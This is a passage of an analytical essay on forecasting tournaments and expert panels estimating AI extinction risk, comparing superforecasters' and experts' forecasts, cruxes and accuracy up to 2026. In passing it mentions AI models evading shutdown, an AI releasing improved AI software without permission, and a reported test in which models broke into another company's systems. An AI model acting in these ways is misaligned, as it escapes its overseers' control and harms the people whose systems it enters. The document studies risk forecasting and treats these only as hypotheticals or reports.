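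Sceptics would worry more if they saw weapons that could kill everyone, or an AI system that had actually tried to gain power. Deadlier technology would probably worry them because many thought people too hard to kill. Such technology would not change the median concerned participant's view at all. Most of that group seem to have already assumed that a sufficiently capable AI system could find a way to kill everyone.

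The question about alignment researchers was the most divergent crux due by 2030. Riley put the risk at 30%, and would halve that estimate if the researchers became less worried or raise it to 33.8% if they didn't. Claire, a sceptic who put the risk at one in a billion, would not change her estimate either way. Both thought the researchers were unlikely to change their minds, so Riley and Claire should expect their disagreement to grow by about a tenth. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered this question said the answer would make no difference to them.

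With only 11 people on each side, small differences in these rankings mean little. The organisers tested how stable the rankings were by repeatedly drawing new groups of 11 at random from the existing participants, allowing repeats, and ranking the questions again each time. The concerned group's top questions stayed near the top. Among the sceptics, the question about superforecasters beat any given rival in about three quarters of the samples, but the order of most other questions was largely noise. The study later appeared in a peer-reviewed journal as Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025), *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

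The ten-minute answers could also be very rough. Participants made quick forecasts on whether the US government would adopt at least four of 12 proposed AI policies, and later spent an hour on a version that required five. Requiring another policy should have lowered the forecasts. The concerned group's median fell from 65% to 36%, but the sceptics' rose from 15% to 50%. The second version may have allowed a few more months, but that can hardly explain such a rise.

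### Popular topics that would change little

Several subjects that come up constantly in arguments about AI were poor cruxes. The median person in each group would not change their estimate on learning whether US economic growth had averaged at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030, whether AI systems had written published review articles and top-ten phone apps, or whether concern about AI had become a partisan issue.

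The concerned group gave an 80% chance that the US government would require tests of AI systems before their release, and the sceptics gave 10%. This was one of the study's largest disagreements about the near future, but neither group's median estimate of the risk depended on whether testing became mandatory. Their disagreement about what the government will do therefore seems to explain little of their disagreement about extinction.

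Many participants doubted that AI had much to do with economic growth, or noted that 4% growth would not be very surprising, since the US economy had grown that fast in the late 1990s. Progress in programming was little better as a crux. Both groups expected AI to be writing long programs without bugs before 2030 (the concerned group gave 65% and the sceptics 70%), and the median sceptic would have the same estimate of extinction risk whether it happened or not. Although the sceptics didn't expect AI to kill everyone, they thought it more likely than the concerned group did that AI would solve one of a list of famous open problems in mathematics.

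Some questions failed because of how the organisers had worded them. Both groups thought instrumental convergence mattered, but the median participant would learn nothing from four peer-reviewed demonstrations of it in AI models. One concerned participant, Ume, thought such demonstrations would be easy to produce. A yes would therefore not be evidence of how a powerful system would behave outside the laboratory.

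The most informative question for the concerned group was about 15% growth in world output by 2070. It was worth 8.93% of the maximum to the median concerned participant and 0.02% to the median sceptic. Across both groups, ten people thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four saw no effect. Some thought it would mean that people had learned to control very powerful AI, and others thought it would mean that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous. Participants may therefore still disagree about what such growth means even if it occurs.

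### When colleagues change their minds

Each group's most informative question with a 2030 deadline was whether people it already trusted would change their minds: superforecasters for the sceptics and alignment researchers for the concerned group. The superforecaster question scored 1.15% of the maximum informativeness for the median sceptic and 0.43% for the median concerned participant. The alignment researcher question scored 2.43% for the median concerned participant and zero for the median sceptic.

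Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that this has more to do with trust in peers' evidence than with conformity. The sizes of the changes give some support to that view. If the median superforecaster went to 5% or more, the median sceptic would go only to 1%, whereas someone who mainly wanted to agree with their peers would presumably move closer to 5%. If three of the five alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant would cut theirs by about three quarters. That is a larger cut than they would need to match the researchers, and it looks like a response to whatever important news had changed the researchers' minds. This evidence is modest, since people can conform only partly and "halved" could include larger falls.

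Gus, one of the sceptics, wrote that the researchers "seem to think very differently to me", so if they weren't convincing now, it was unclear why it should matter if they later changed their minds. Gus added that it would depend on why they had changed. This also suggests that Gus was weighing evidence rather than conforming, because people who think a group reasons badly will learn little from its conclusions.

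During the project, however, one sceptic doubled a very low estimate because most other people's were higher, citing the "wisdom of the crowds". Another raised theirs partly after learning more about how much danger some of the technology's own developers saw, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. So at least one sceptic gave some weight to views from outside the superforecasting world.

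An experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers would give all participants the same new evidence about AI, but tell only half that their colleagues had changed their minds because of it. If participants treat their colleagues' change of mind only as a sign of evidence, hearing about it should make little difference, since they have already seen that evidence. If it makes a large difference, conformity probably plays a role. Even that result would not show that dread produced the experts' original estimates.

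### The search for better questions

Rosenberg and colleagues had hoped to find stronger cruxes. But they argue that when people disagree a lot, no single question is likely to bring them much closer, because if such a question existed, they would already disagree less. In one of their invented examples of a nearly perfect crux, Alice puts the risk of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. They agree that extinction is very likely if AI causes an enormous economic boom by 2030 and very unlikely if it doesn't, so learning whether the boom happened would settle almost all of their disagreement. For this to work, Alice must give the boom about a 1% chance and Bob 44%. Their disagreement about extinction would have to come entirely from a disagreement about the next few years, which wasn't the case for most participants.

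Arithmetic also limits how much a very confident person can expect to revise their estimate. A sceptic at 0.1% cannot consistently give more than a 10% chance to any event that would raise their estimate to 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% risk already accounts for the whole 0.1%. Seven years is also a small part of the time between 2023 and 2100.

Answers to several cruxes together might be worth much more than the answer to one, but the collaboration didn't test this because it asked about each crux separately. Ten questions each worth 5% of the maximum could together be worth nearly half of it if they were unrelated, or little more than 5% if they all measured the same thing. Many of the cruxes are probably related. For example, if evaluators find that AI models can evade shutdown, it becomes more likely that an AI system will write and release better AI software without permission.

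The Forecasting Research Institute's Conditional Trees project, a second search for informative questions, took such connections into account. It used AI experts' forecasts to build a tree of conditional probabilities. A tree might start with whether evaluators find dangerous capabilities by 2030, then branch into what experts would expect in each case. Suppose an expert who puts the risk at 20% would lower it to 17% if evaluators found nothing, and then to 5% if researchers also solved alignment. Asking about each event separately could miss how much the two together would lower the expert's forecast. The organisers of the collaboration also considered cruxes that experts had suggested for the trees, so the two searches were not fully independent.

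People may also not know what would change their minds. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) tested this on language models in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* They first asked a model which facts its forecasts of basketball games and world events would depend on. Then they had it forecast the same events many times and looked for the facts on which those forecasts differed. The two lists overlapped less than they would have by chance. This result may not apply to people, but the method could work on them too. Researchers could look for the factual claims that separate high forecasts from low ones, and compare those with the cruxes that forecasters name.

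### Evidence that would lower the estimates

The concerned group's answers suggest that its estimates depend at least partly on how likely extinction is. The median estimate would fall from 25% to 2% if experts accepted a solution to alignment, to 9% after an enforced international pause of at least six months in developing more capable AI, and to 10% if investment in AI dropped to a quarter of its 2021 level. Each of these events would make extinction less likely without making it any less terrible.

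A critic could reply that it is easy to promise to change your mind after an event you don't expect. The concerned group gave the alignment solution and the pause a 5% chance each, and the fall in investment a 12% chance. Two of the events that would reassure it most also depend on people it already trusts. The researchers in one question were specialists in alignment, and in the other, experts chosen by the group would decide whether the solution worked. A sceptic with a good argument would have to convince these experts before either event could happen.

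But concerned participants often said particular policies would make little difference to their estimates, and three of them still lowered their estimates during the project because of the public and political response to AI. If anything, they responded to events more than they had predicted. Their predictions of how events would change their estimates were also generally unstable. In quick forecasts, the median concerned participant said that two AI disasters, the second with a higher threshold for deaths or damage, would take their estimate to 37%. After about an hour's thought, the median was 17%, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%.

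Every question due by 2030 had low VOI, which supports a weaker version of Furedi's complaint. Most of the concerned group's estimate rests on theory about AI systems far more capable than those of 2023, and little that happens by 2030 will test that theory directly. But the sceptics have the same problem. Their belief that society will adapt in time is also about the distant future, and no outcome by 2030 would change it much.

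The two sides remain far apart on the risk even when both assume the same event has happened, as we would expect if they began with different assumptions. If METR or a similar group found the three abilities, the median estimates would be 25% for the concerned group and 1% for the sceptics. The concerned group's odds would then be 33 times the sceptics', down from 333 times at the start of the project. If an AI system wrote and released better AI software without permission, the estimates would be 30% and 0.21%, and the odds would still differ by a factor of about 200. Part of the gap may come from imagining different versions of the same event. A sceptic may picture a model that barely passes the test, while a concerned participant pictures one that nobody can switch off.

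Concerned participants who thought the METR question had a substantial chance of resolving yes have also committed themselves to becoming less worried if it resolves no. Their estimates should fall only slightly, by a few percentage points in Yael's case. If there is no such finding by 2031 and their estimates haven't changed, and no other bad news explains why, that would be better evidence of worst-case reasoning than anything they said in 2023.

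## How the forecasts scored by mid-2025

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute counts 172 questions, apparently because many of the original 59 covered several dates. It published the scores in September 2025 in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The questions covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, bioweapons and nuclear weapons. The experts forecast AI progress more accurately than the superforecasters did, as we would expect if the experts knew more about AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions.

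### The overall scores

Forecasters gave probabilities for some questions and quantities, such as prices, for others. The institute reported differences in accuracy in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores are spread. The most accurate group was only 0.18 standard deviations better than the least accurate. If scores follow a bell curve, that is the difference between ranking 50th and 43rd out of 100 people. The difference was not statistically significant, so luck could easily explain it.

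The experts had an advantage because the institute judged them on questions in their own field, but they still did no better than superforecasters, who answered questions on every subject. However, the study shows only that any overall difference was too small to detect with 38 questions. The experts could also have done better on one subject and worse on another, with the differences cancelling out.

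Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants failed to beat two simple methods: predicting that nothing would change, and extending the current trend. The institute says these methods did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about things that change slowly.

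Expecting little change, one of the suspected biases of superforecasters, would have helped on many of these questions. The no-change method would also predict that humanity will never die out, and it would be right every year until extinction happened, so its good score is not evidence of how likely extinction is.

The participants' median forecasts were more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change method, but none that they beat extending the trend. The 3% and 0.38% for extinction are also medians, so they may be better than most individual estimates. But a median removes only errors that differ from person to person, not those that nearly everyone shares, and nearly everyone underestimated AI.

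### Four questions about AI

Three of the AI questions were about benchmarks, standard sets of problems that researchers use to compare systems. MATH consists of problems in the style of school mathematics competitions. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, including law and medicine. QuALITY tests whether a system can answer questions about passages several thousand words long. The fourth question was when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for the world's best secondary-school students.

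The table gives the probability each group assigned to the results AI systems achieved, presumably including any better results. The last column is the experts' probability divided by the superforecasters'.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
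| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

The experts did better than the superforecasters on all four, but neither group did well. The experts' average squared error, where lower is better, was 0.58, and the superforecasters' was 0.82. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

The Olympiad result surprised both groups most. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that in 2024 two Google DeepMind systems reached the silver-medal standard with 28 of 42 points. They needed experts to translate the problems into formal language, and they ran for days. A year later the company's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold standard with 35 points, working in ordinary language within the time limit for human contestants. The contest uses new problems, so the system could not have memorised the answers. Scores on public benchmarks are less reliable because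 the questions may have appeared in the training data. *Riemann-Bench* (2026), which introduces a private set of research-level problems, cites growing evidence of such contamination.

However, participants were forecasting the year an AI system would win gold at the Olympiad, so the question could only have resolved this early if AI progress was fast. If no system had won gold by mid-2025, the question would still be open, and people who expected slow progress would not yet have received credit for it. Counting such questions as soon as they resolve makes forecasters look more surprised by AI than they will once all the questions have resolved. A 2.3% forecast for something that happened is still a bad miss, but the four results are not a random sample of AI questions.

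### Earlier misses, and the money behind AI

Forecasters had underestimated AI before. In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest in which professional superforecasters predicted AI scores on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), their forecasts were far too low. Forecasts were too low again in a follow-up contest for 2023 on the same benchmarks, and experts underestimated progress even more than the other forecasters. So expertise in AI does not reliably lead to better forecasts of its pace.

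Steinhardt's own forecasts for 2023 were much closer. The MATH result, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of the range he had predicted, and the MMLU result, 86.4%, fell at the 66th, where the 50th is the middle of the range. He may have learned from seeing how badly people did in the first contest. This suggests that people can get better at forecasting the pace of AI without settling deeper questions about what goals AI systems will have.

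Forecasters don't always underestimate AI, either. A researcher at Open Philanthropy pooled the AI questions from tournaments on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, and found no evidence of bias in either direction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that later median forecasts were mostly close to the actual results.

Part of the problem in the 2022 tournament may have been that participants expected companies to spend too little. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares their forecasts with estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Epoch's estimates of yearly growth in spending on the largest training runs ranged from 34% to 91.4%, while the superforecasters' ranged from 6.4% to 11% and the experts' from 5.7% to 19.5%. Spending takes between six and seven years to double at 11% a year, the top of the superforecasters'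 range, but less than two and a half years at 34%, the bottom of Epoch's.

Epoch's figures are also estimates, and the expert figures include forecasts from specialists in other risks. But the comparison suggests that the experts had no private knowledge of how much money was coming. For improvements in algorithms, which let a system do more with the same computing power, the experts' range was 0.15 to 0.23 powers of ten a year, slightly above the superforecasters' 0.09 to 0.2. Epoch's range was 0.21 to 0.65.

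Discussion may even have made some expert forecasts worse. On a question about the computing power behind AI in 2030, the experts started far above the superforecasters, then lowered their forecasts by more than the superforecasters raised theirs. That question is still open, but if computing power keeps growing quickly, discussion will have led the experts away from a more accurate forecast. In that case, some of them had useful information about the pace of AI and failed to pass it on.

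### Where the experts expected too much change

Both groups made the opposite mistake on climate technology, expecting too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, but the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

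The superforecasters do not always expect too little change, since they overestimated carbon capture by a factor of 32. Any bias they have must be narrower than a general tendency to underestimate change. For example, they may be slow to accept that a technology is improving at an accelerating rate.

In all six comparisons, the experts expected more change than the superforecasters did. This made the experts more accurate on AI, which moved quickly, and less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture, which didn't. The same pattern would appear if specialists tend to expect rapid progress in the technology they study, whether or not they have special insight into its speed. That tendency might largely explain both why AI experts beat the superforecasters and why climate experts lost to them.

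These results show little sign of dread. The climate experts were too hopeful about two technologies for limiting climate damage, and the AI experts expected systems to improve more slowly than they did. But these are weak tests for dread, because a benchmark score isn't frightening in itself, and someone can be hopeful about a remedy while exaggerating the disaster it is meant to prevent. The resolved questions about bioweapons and nuclear weapons are better tests. Even on those, as the earlier example of forecasts for rare events showed, someone who moderately exaggerates the danger scores only slightly worse over a few dozen questions.

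### How many tests the AI questions amount to

The four AI results look like strong evidence that the experts understood the pace of AI better. If the results were independent, we could multiply the ratios in the table, and together they would favour the experts' view over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1 (2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7).

But the four results were not independent. Companies built larger language models, trained them on more data and found ways to make them reason step by step. These changes would improve a system's performance on competition problems, exams and long passages at once. Someone who underestimated companies' spending would therefore have been wrong about all four for the same reason.

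If k results all have the same correlation r with each other, they carry roughly as much information as k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r) independent ones. Nobody has measured the correlation here, but if it is 0.8, four results carry as much information as 4 ÷ 3.4, or about 1.2, independent ones, and the evidence favours the experts by something like 3 to 1. This is some evidence, but a single lucky guess about the growth of language models could have produced it.

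The 38 questions as a whole are not fully independent either. Two questions about the cost of green technology may both depend on energy prices, for example, so the scores rest on fewer than 38 separate tests.

### Accuracy and beliefs about extinction

The institute found that the correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about the various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. These correlations therefore give no reason to favour the superforecasters' low estimate of extinction. The institute also divided participants into quarters by accuracy and compared each quarter's median estimates of risk, with 95% intervals. With 169 participants, a quarter contains at most 43 people, so a few individuals can move its median substantially.

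The result makes a strong relationship between forecasting skill and low estimates of risk unlikely, but a study of this size could miss a modest one. With all 169 people, a correlation has to be at least about 0.15 in either direction to be statistically significant. Suppose the true correlation is 0.3, but only 30% of the variation in people's scores reflects skill and the rest is luck. The measured correlation would then average about 0.16 (0.3 × √0.3), and it would fall short of significance nearly half the time.

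The near-zero correlation also reflects accuracy on all the questions, including those about hydrogen and carbon capture, so it doesn't show whether people who foresaw the progress of AI were more worried about it. The AI experts did better on the AI questions and gave higher estimates of extinction, but they differed from the superforecasters in many other ways. Comparing people within each group would be more useful. If superforecasters who predicted AI progress well gave higher estimates than other superforecasters, that would suggest that understanding AI better leads people to worry more.

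Experts and superforecasters disagreed strongly about extinction but gave similar answers to many of the tournament's short-run questions, so the outcomes of those questions could not help to decide between the two groups.

### From the pace of AI to extinction

The AI results give the missing-information explanation some support. The superforecasters underestimated progress by more than the experts did, and knowing what the experts expected did not correct this. It is tempting to conclude that they must also have underestimated the chance of extinction. That needs another step, which becomes clearer if we split the estimate in two:

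chance of extinction by 2100 = chance of powerful AI by 2100 × chance of extinction if it arrives

If we ignore the chance that weaker AI causes extinction, the risk of extinction from AI is the probability that powerful AI arrives by 2100 multiplied by the probability that it then causes extinction. Faster progress bears directly on the first probability, but the sceptics in the 2023 collaboration had already put that at 90%. Their final estimate for existential catastrophe, a slightly different outcome, was 0.12%, which implies a second probability of about 0.13%. If the benchmark results had made the median sceptic certain that powerful AI would arrive by 2100, the overall estimate would have risen only from 0.12% to 0.13%. The concerned group gave an 88% chance of powerful AI and a 20% chance of catastrophe, which implies a second probability of about 23%. Nearly all of the disagreement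 is therefore about what happens once powerful AI exists, which the four AI results don't test.

The date still matters somewhat. Powerful AI would have 65 years to cause a catastrophe before 2100 if it arrived in 2035, compared with 30 years if it arrived in 2070. If a sceptic moved the expected arrival from 2070 to 2035 and thought the yearly risk afterwards was small and constant, their estimate would slightly more than double, from 0.12% to 0.26%. It could rise further if they also decided that governments would have too little time to respond, but a gold medal in mathematics is only indirect evidence for that.

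The superforecasters in the tournament had more room to revise their views on timing. Assuming AGI by 2070 raised their median estimate of extinction more than fourfold, to about half the experts' original figure. Raising only the superforecasters' estimate would close much of the gap, but the experts had also underestimated AI progress, and the same assumption tripled their median. Most of the gap therefore remains if both groups expect faster progress.

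A defender of the experts could argue more generally that people who came closer on AI capabilities deserve more trust about AI as a whole. This is reasonable up to a point, since someone who understands how these systems learn may be better placed to judge whether they will acquire dangerous goals. But people can forecast benchmark scores well by following trends in spending and past results, without understanding what goes on inside a system. Similarly, someone might predict how many cars will be on the road in 2030 without knowing how many people they will kill. And if we judged experts' fears by their technology forecasts, we would have to trust the climate experts less because they were wrong about hydrogen.

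It is also uncertain how far into the future any forecasting skill extends. *Long range subjective probability*, a study of forecasts made 10 to 25 years ahead, contrasts sceptics, who expect accuracy to disappear quickly, with "meliorists", who expect some subjects to remain predictable. The study describes its aim as a modest proof of concept. The tournament's extinction questions reach three times as far ahead as the longest of those forecasts. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* adds that estimates of existential risk from AI, unlike almost all other numerical forecasts, are not based on a validated method.

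### The questions due in 2030

The next batch of tournament questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the dangers of superintelligent machines, will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has, that would be strong further evidence that the experts understood the pace of AI better than the superforecasters, but it wouldn't show how dangerous AGI is.

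Other questions concern the share of people in rich countries who are working or looking for work, and the share of the US economy that comes from software and information services. These are more relevant to the sceptics' case than exam scores are, because many sceptics expected society to adopt capable AI slowly. If AI caused a sharp fall in the share of people working, that would count against the sceptics' view. Little change by 2030 would match their prediction, but it would barely count against the concerned group's view, because that group's median date for AI displacing humans was 2045.

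## Later surveys and other forecasters, 2023 to 2026

If the AI experts of 2022 knew something that the superforecasters did not, the superforecasters have since had a good chance to learn it. ChatGPT came out soon after the tournament ended, and AI has been in the news almost daily ever since. So if missing information explains the disagreement, the superforecasters' estimates of the risk should have risen towards the experts'. By the spring of 2026 the gap had narrowed a lot, but mainly because the experts' median was lower, and that median came from a different group of experts.

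### The panel's catastrophe forecasts

The newer figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute set up in 2025 to question experts, superforecasters and the public about AI every month. LEAP's expert group has 339 members from industry, academia and policy (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*), whereas the tournament's AI medians came from about 30 people.

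In the ninth wave of the survey, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the institute asked about an AI catastrophe, defined as in 2022 as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Insider.gr, a Greek news site summarising a Bloomberg article, gives the medians for both groups. The table compares them with the tournament's medians.

| AI catastrophe | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
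| 2022 tournament | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| | Ratio | 35 | 6.8 | 5.6 |
| 2026 panel | Superforecasters | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
| | AI experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| | Ratio | 3 | 2.3 | 2.1 |

The 2026 figures are second-hand, but the experts' medians fall, as expected, between the medians the institute itself published for slow and rapid AI progress.

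The superforecasters' median forecast for 2100 rose by about an eighth, while the experts' fell by more than half. Measured in odds, the superforecasters' rise accounts for only about a ninth of the narrowing of the gap between the two groups. We would expect it to account for more if the experts of 2022 had been right about the danger for reasons that later became public.

The forecasts for 2030 fit the missing-information explanation better. The superforecasters' figure rose tenfold even though the period it covered had shrunk from more than eight years to less than five, so the implied yearly risk rose about 18-fold. They seem to have decided that AI could become dangerous much sooner than they had thought. But both 2030 figures are tiny, and the total for the century hardly changed.

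We can't tell from these medians whether any expert grew less worried. Suppose 20 of 30 experts put the risk at 15% and the other ten at 2%, so the median is 15%. If a new survey reaches 300 experts, of whom 120 say 15% and 180 say 2%, the median drops to 2% without anyone changing their mind. Something like this could easily have happened here, because the tournament's experts were volunteers, many of them with ties to effective altruism. The lower median is therefore some evidence for the selection explanation, but not proof, because experts may also have been reassured by the attention governments started paying to AI, as a few of the concerned participants in the collaboration were.

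A survey's results depend on which experts it includes. Tim Harford, a columnist for the Financial Times, quotes Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. The panel's median expert gave a 2% chance that a tenth of humanity would die by 2050. A survey of people who do Hubinger's job would probably have a very different median from one that also includes economists and policy researchers.

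The superforecasters' medians are a little easier to compare, because everyone in both groups needed a forecasting record. Still, the published figures do not follow the same individuals from 2022 to 2026. They also cover only catastrophe, so we have no newer figures to set beside the 3% and 0.38% for extinction. The survey also closed before late July, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test, according to Insider.gr. A later wave could show whether superforecasters treat such an incident as a warning about catastrophe or as an ordinary security failure.

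### How superforecasters changed their minds about AI

Superforecasters did revise their views of the technology, and here we can follow the same people over time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the panel's eighth wave, in April and May 2026, which repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about how much AI will have changed society by 2040. Panelists divided their probabilities among the levels of a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Credit cards are level 7, electricity is level 8, agriculture is level 9 and the rise of humans is level 10.

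Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters moved almost twice as far, which roughly halved the gap between the groups in nine months. Although 74% of individuals stayed within one level of their earlier answer, the most common view among superforecasters shifted from AI most likely being a technology of the decade in 2025 to a technology of the century in 2026.

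The missing-information explanation predicts this, and because the same people answered twice, a change of sample can't account for it. But the scale measures how much AI changes the world, for better or worse, so someone who moves from level 7 to level 8 may be expecting cheap electricity and new medicines.

On some questions, superforecasters now expect faster progress than experts do. The institute asked when an AI model would succeed four times out of five at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert said 2030. Both groups gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the superforecasters' median date for it is 2047 and the experts' is 2050.

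In 2022, superforecasters gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. Part of the change comes from the definition, because the panel's covers only non-physical work, while the earlier one roughly required AI that could replace all human labour. Even so, these answers strongly suggest that superforecasters now expect very capable AI much sooner.

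The shift came late and is incomplete. In METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025), superforecasters gave an 8% chance, and experts 20%, that the rate of progress in "effective compute" would triple by 2029. Effective compute combines the amount of computing power with how efficiently software uses it. The question matters because many people who worry about AI expect it to speed up its own development. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, which covers an earlier wave of the panel, found that the two groups made broadly similar forecasts of AI progress, and that experts expected more progress where the forecasts differed.

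Both groups may still be underestimating AI progress. In the eighth wave, they expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete software tasks of about three and a half hours with 80% success. A model called Mythos reached three hours and six minutes on METR's test in early May, before the survey closed. Astral Codex Ten suggests that AI may be a field where the forecasting method that usually works best, starting from past frequencies and adjusting a little, does worse than reasoning from one big idea, such as the regular gains from building larger models. That would help explain the superforecasters' early misses, and it would mean their method might also fail on other questions about AI, including questions about its dangers.

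### Why faster AI did not bring higher risk estimates

Superforecasters have come to expect powerful AI sooner, yet their median for catastrophe by 2100 has barely moved. Their own earlier answers suggest that it should have. After the tournament, their median for extinction by 2100 was 0.225%, or 1% if they assumed AGI by 2070. Given a 13% chance of AGI by then, the risk without it must have been about 0.11%. If superforecasters now give AGI about a 40% chance by 2047 (half of 80%), the same reasoning leads to an overall risk of about 0.47%:

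0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 0.11% ≈ 0.47%

That is about double the original figure. The calculation is rough because it concerns extinction rather than catastrophe, mixes two definitions of AGI and treats medians as if they were one person's answers. But the difference between a doubling and a rise of one eighth is large enough to need explaining.

Superforecasters may have become less worried about what AI will do once it arrives. By 2026 they had watched companies release several generations of AI models without a catastrophe, and had seen governments take an interest. A reasonable person could have become more confident about AI's capabilities and less worried about its goals, with the two changes nearly cancelling out. Alternatively, the 2022 answers may have been careless, because few people thought hard about a world with AGI when they expected it to come late or never. A stubborn bias against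 extreme outcomes could produce the same result. We can't tell from the medians which explanation is right.

Insider.gr reports that both groups on the panel roughly doubled their estimates when the institute asked them to assume rapid AI progress. If so, the experts' figure is still about twice the superforecasters' under that assumption, so their remaining disagreement is mostly about something other than the speed of progress. The disagreement is also much smaller than before. A person could move from the superforecasters' odds to the experts' with just one piece of evidence that is about twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't.

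### What happens with slow or rapid progress

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) also reports the ninth wave's median expert probabilities of an AI catastrophe, depending on how fast AI improves up to 2030. These figures are easy to misuse.

| AI progress to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

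With slow progress, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. With rapid progress, it matches or beats the best humans at both mental and physical work.

The experts' medians of 2% for slow progress and 10% for rapid progress can't be compared directly with the 2022 forecasts (2.13% for superforecasters and 12% for experts), which covered every speed of progress at once. Comparing them therefore doesn't show whether the experts have moved toward the superforecasters. A person's overall forecast should be the average of their forecasts for each speed, weighted by how likely they think each speed is. Someone who gives slow progress a 60% chance and rapid progress 40%, and who shares the experts' medians, should give an overall forecast of 5.2% (0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 10%). This is close to the 5% in Insider.gr's account, but the weights are invented and the calculation omits the panel's third scenario,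 moderate progress.

Doing the sum properly requires knowing how likely the panelists think each speed is, which the institute had trouble measuring. It originally asked them what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. Its first report treated the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios, but someone who is 90% sure that progress will be slow may still expect only 60% of the panel to agree. Readers noticed the mistake, and in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, they thanked the institute for correcting the report.

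We also can't infer from the table how the speed of progress affects risk. Progress might be slow because governments had restricted AI, and those restrictions could reduce the danger in other ways. Progress might also be slow until 2030 and then very fast in the 2040s, so the 2% figure doesn't estimate the risk from AI that never gets beyond the assistant stage.

The table counts against the crude form of worst-case reasoning. The death of 800 million people would be just as terrible after slow progress as after rapid progress, but the experts' estimate is five times as high for rapid progress. Their written reasons concern likelihood too. Optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress leaves society less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a very large one.

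### Smaller disasters

The institute also asked about a much milder event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Superforecasters gave this a 70% chance, experts 62% and the public 35%. Superforecasters think AI will probably do serious harm, most likely through errors in critical infrastructure or cyberattacks, but they think it will almost certainly kill far less than a tenth of humanity.

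In the tournament, we couldn't tell whether experts were generally pessimistic or especially prone to exaggerate the worst outcomes. The panel's forecasts help distinguish the two. The experts gave a slightly lower figure than the superforecasters for the mild event, but a figure more than twice as high for the catastrophe by 2050. This pattern fits a tendency to exaggerate the worst outcomes, since general pessimism would have raised both figures.

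But the same pattern would appear if the two groups disagreed about how disasters grow. Dividing the medians for catastrophe by those for the mild event suggests that, if the mild event happens, superforecasters see about a 1 in 80 chance of AI harm reaching the scale of a catastrophe by 2050, and experts about 1 in 31. An expert who thinks AI systems could escape human control has reason to expect more very large disasters without expecting more small ones. The two groups' medians for the mild event are also too close for us to conclude much from which is higher.

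A group can be pessimistic about AI without giving high estimates of harm. Only 42% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters, yet the public gave by far the lowest probability of the mild disaster. The experts gave a 5% chance of a catastrophe this century, but most of them were optimistic about the next 20 years, so they don't seem to be pessimistic in general.

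### Skilled forecasters who worry about AI

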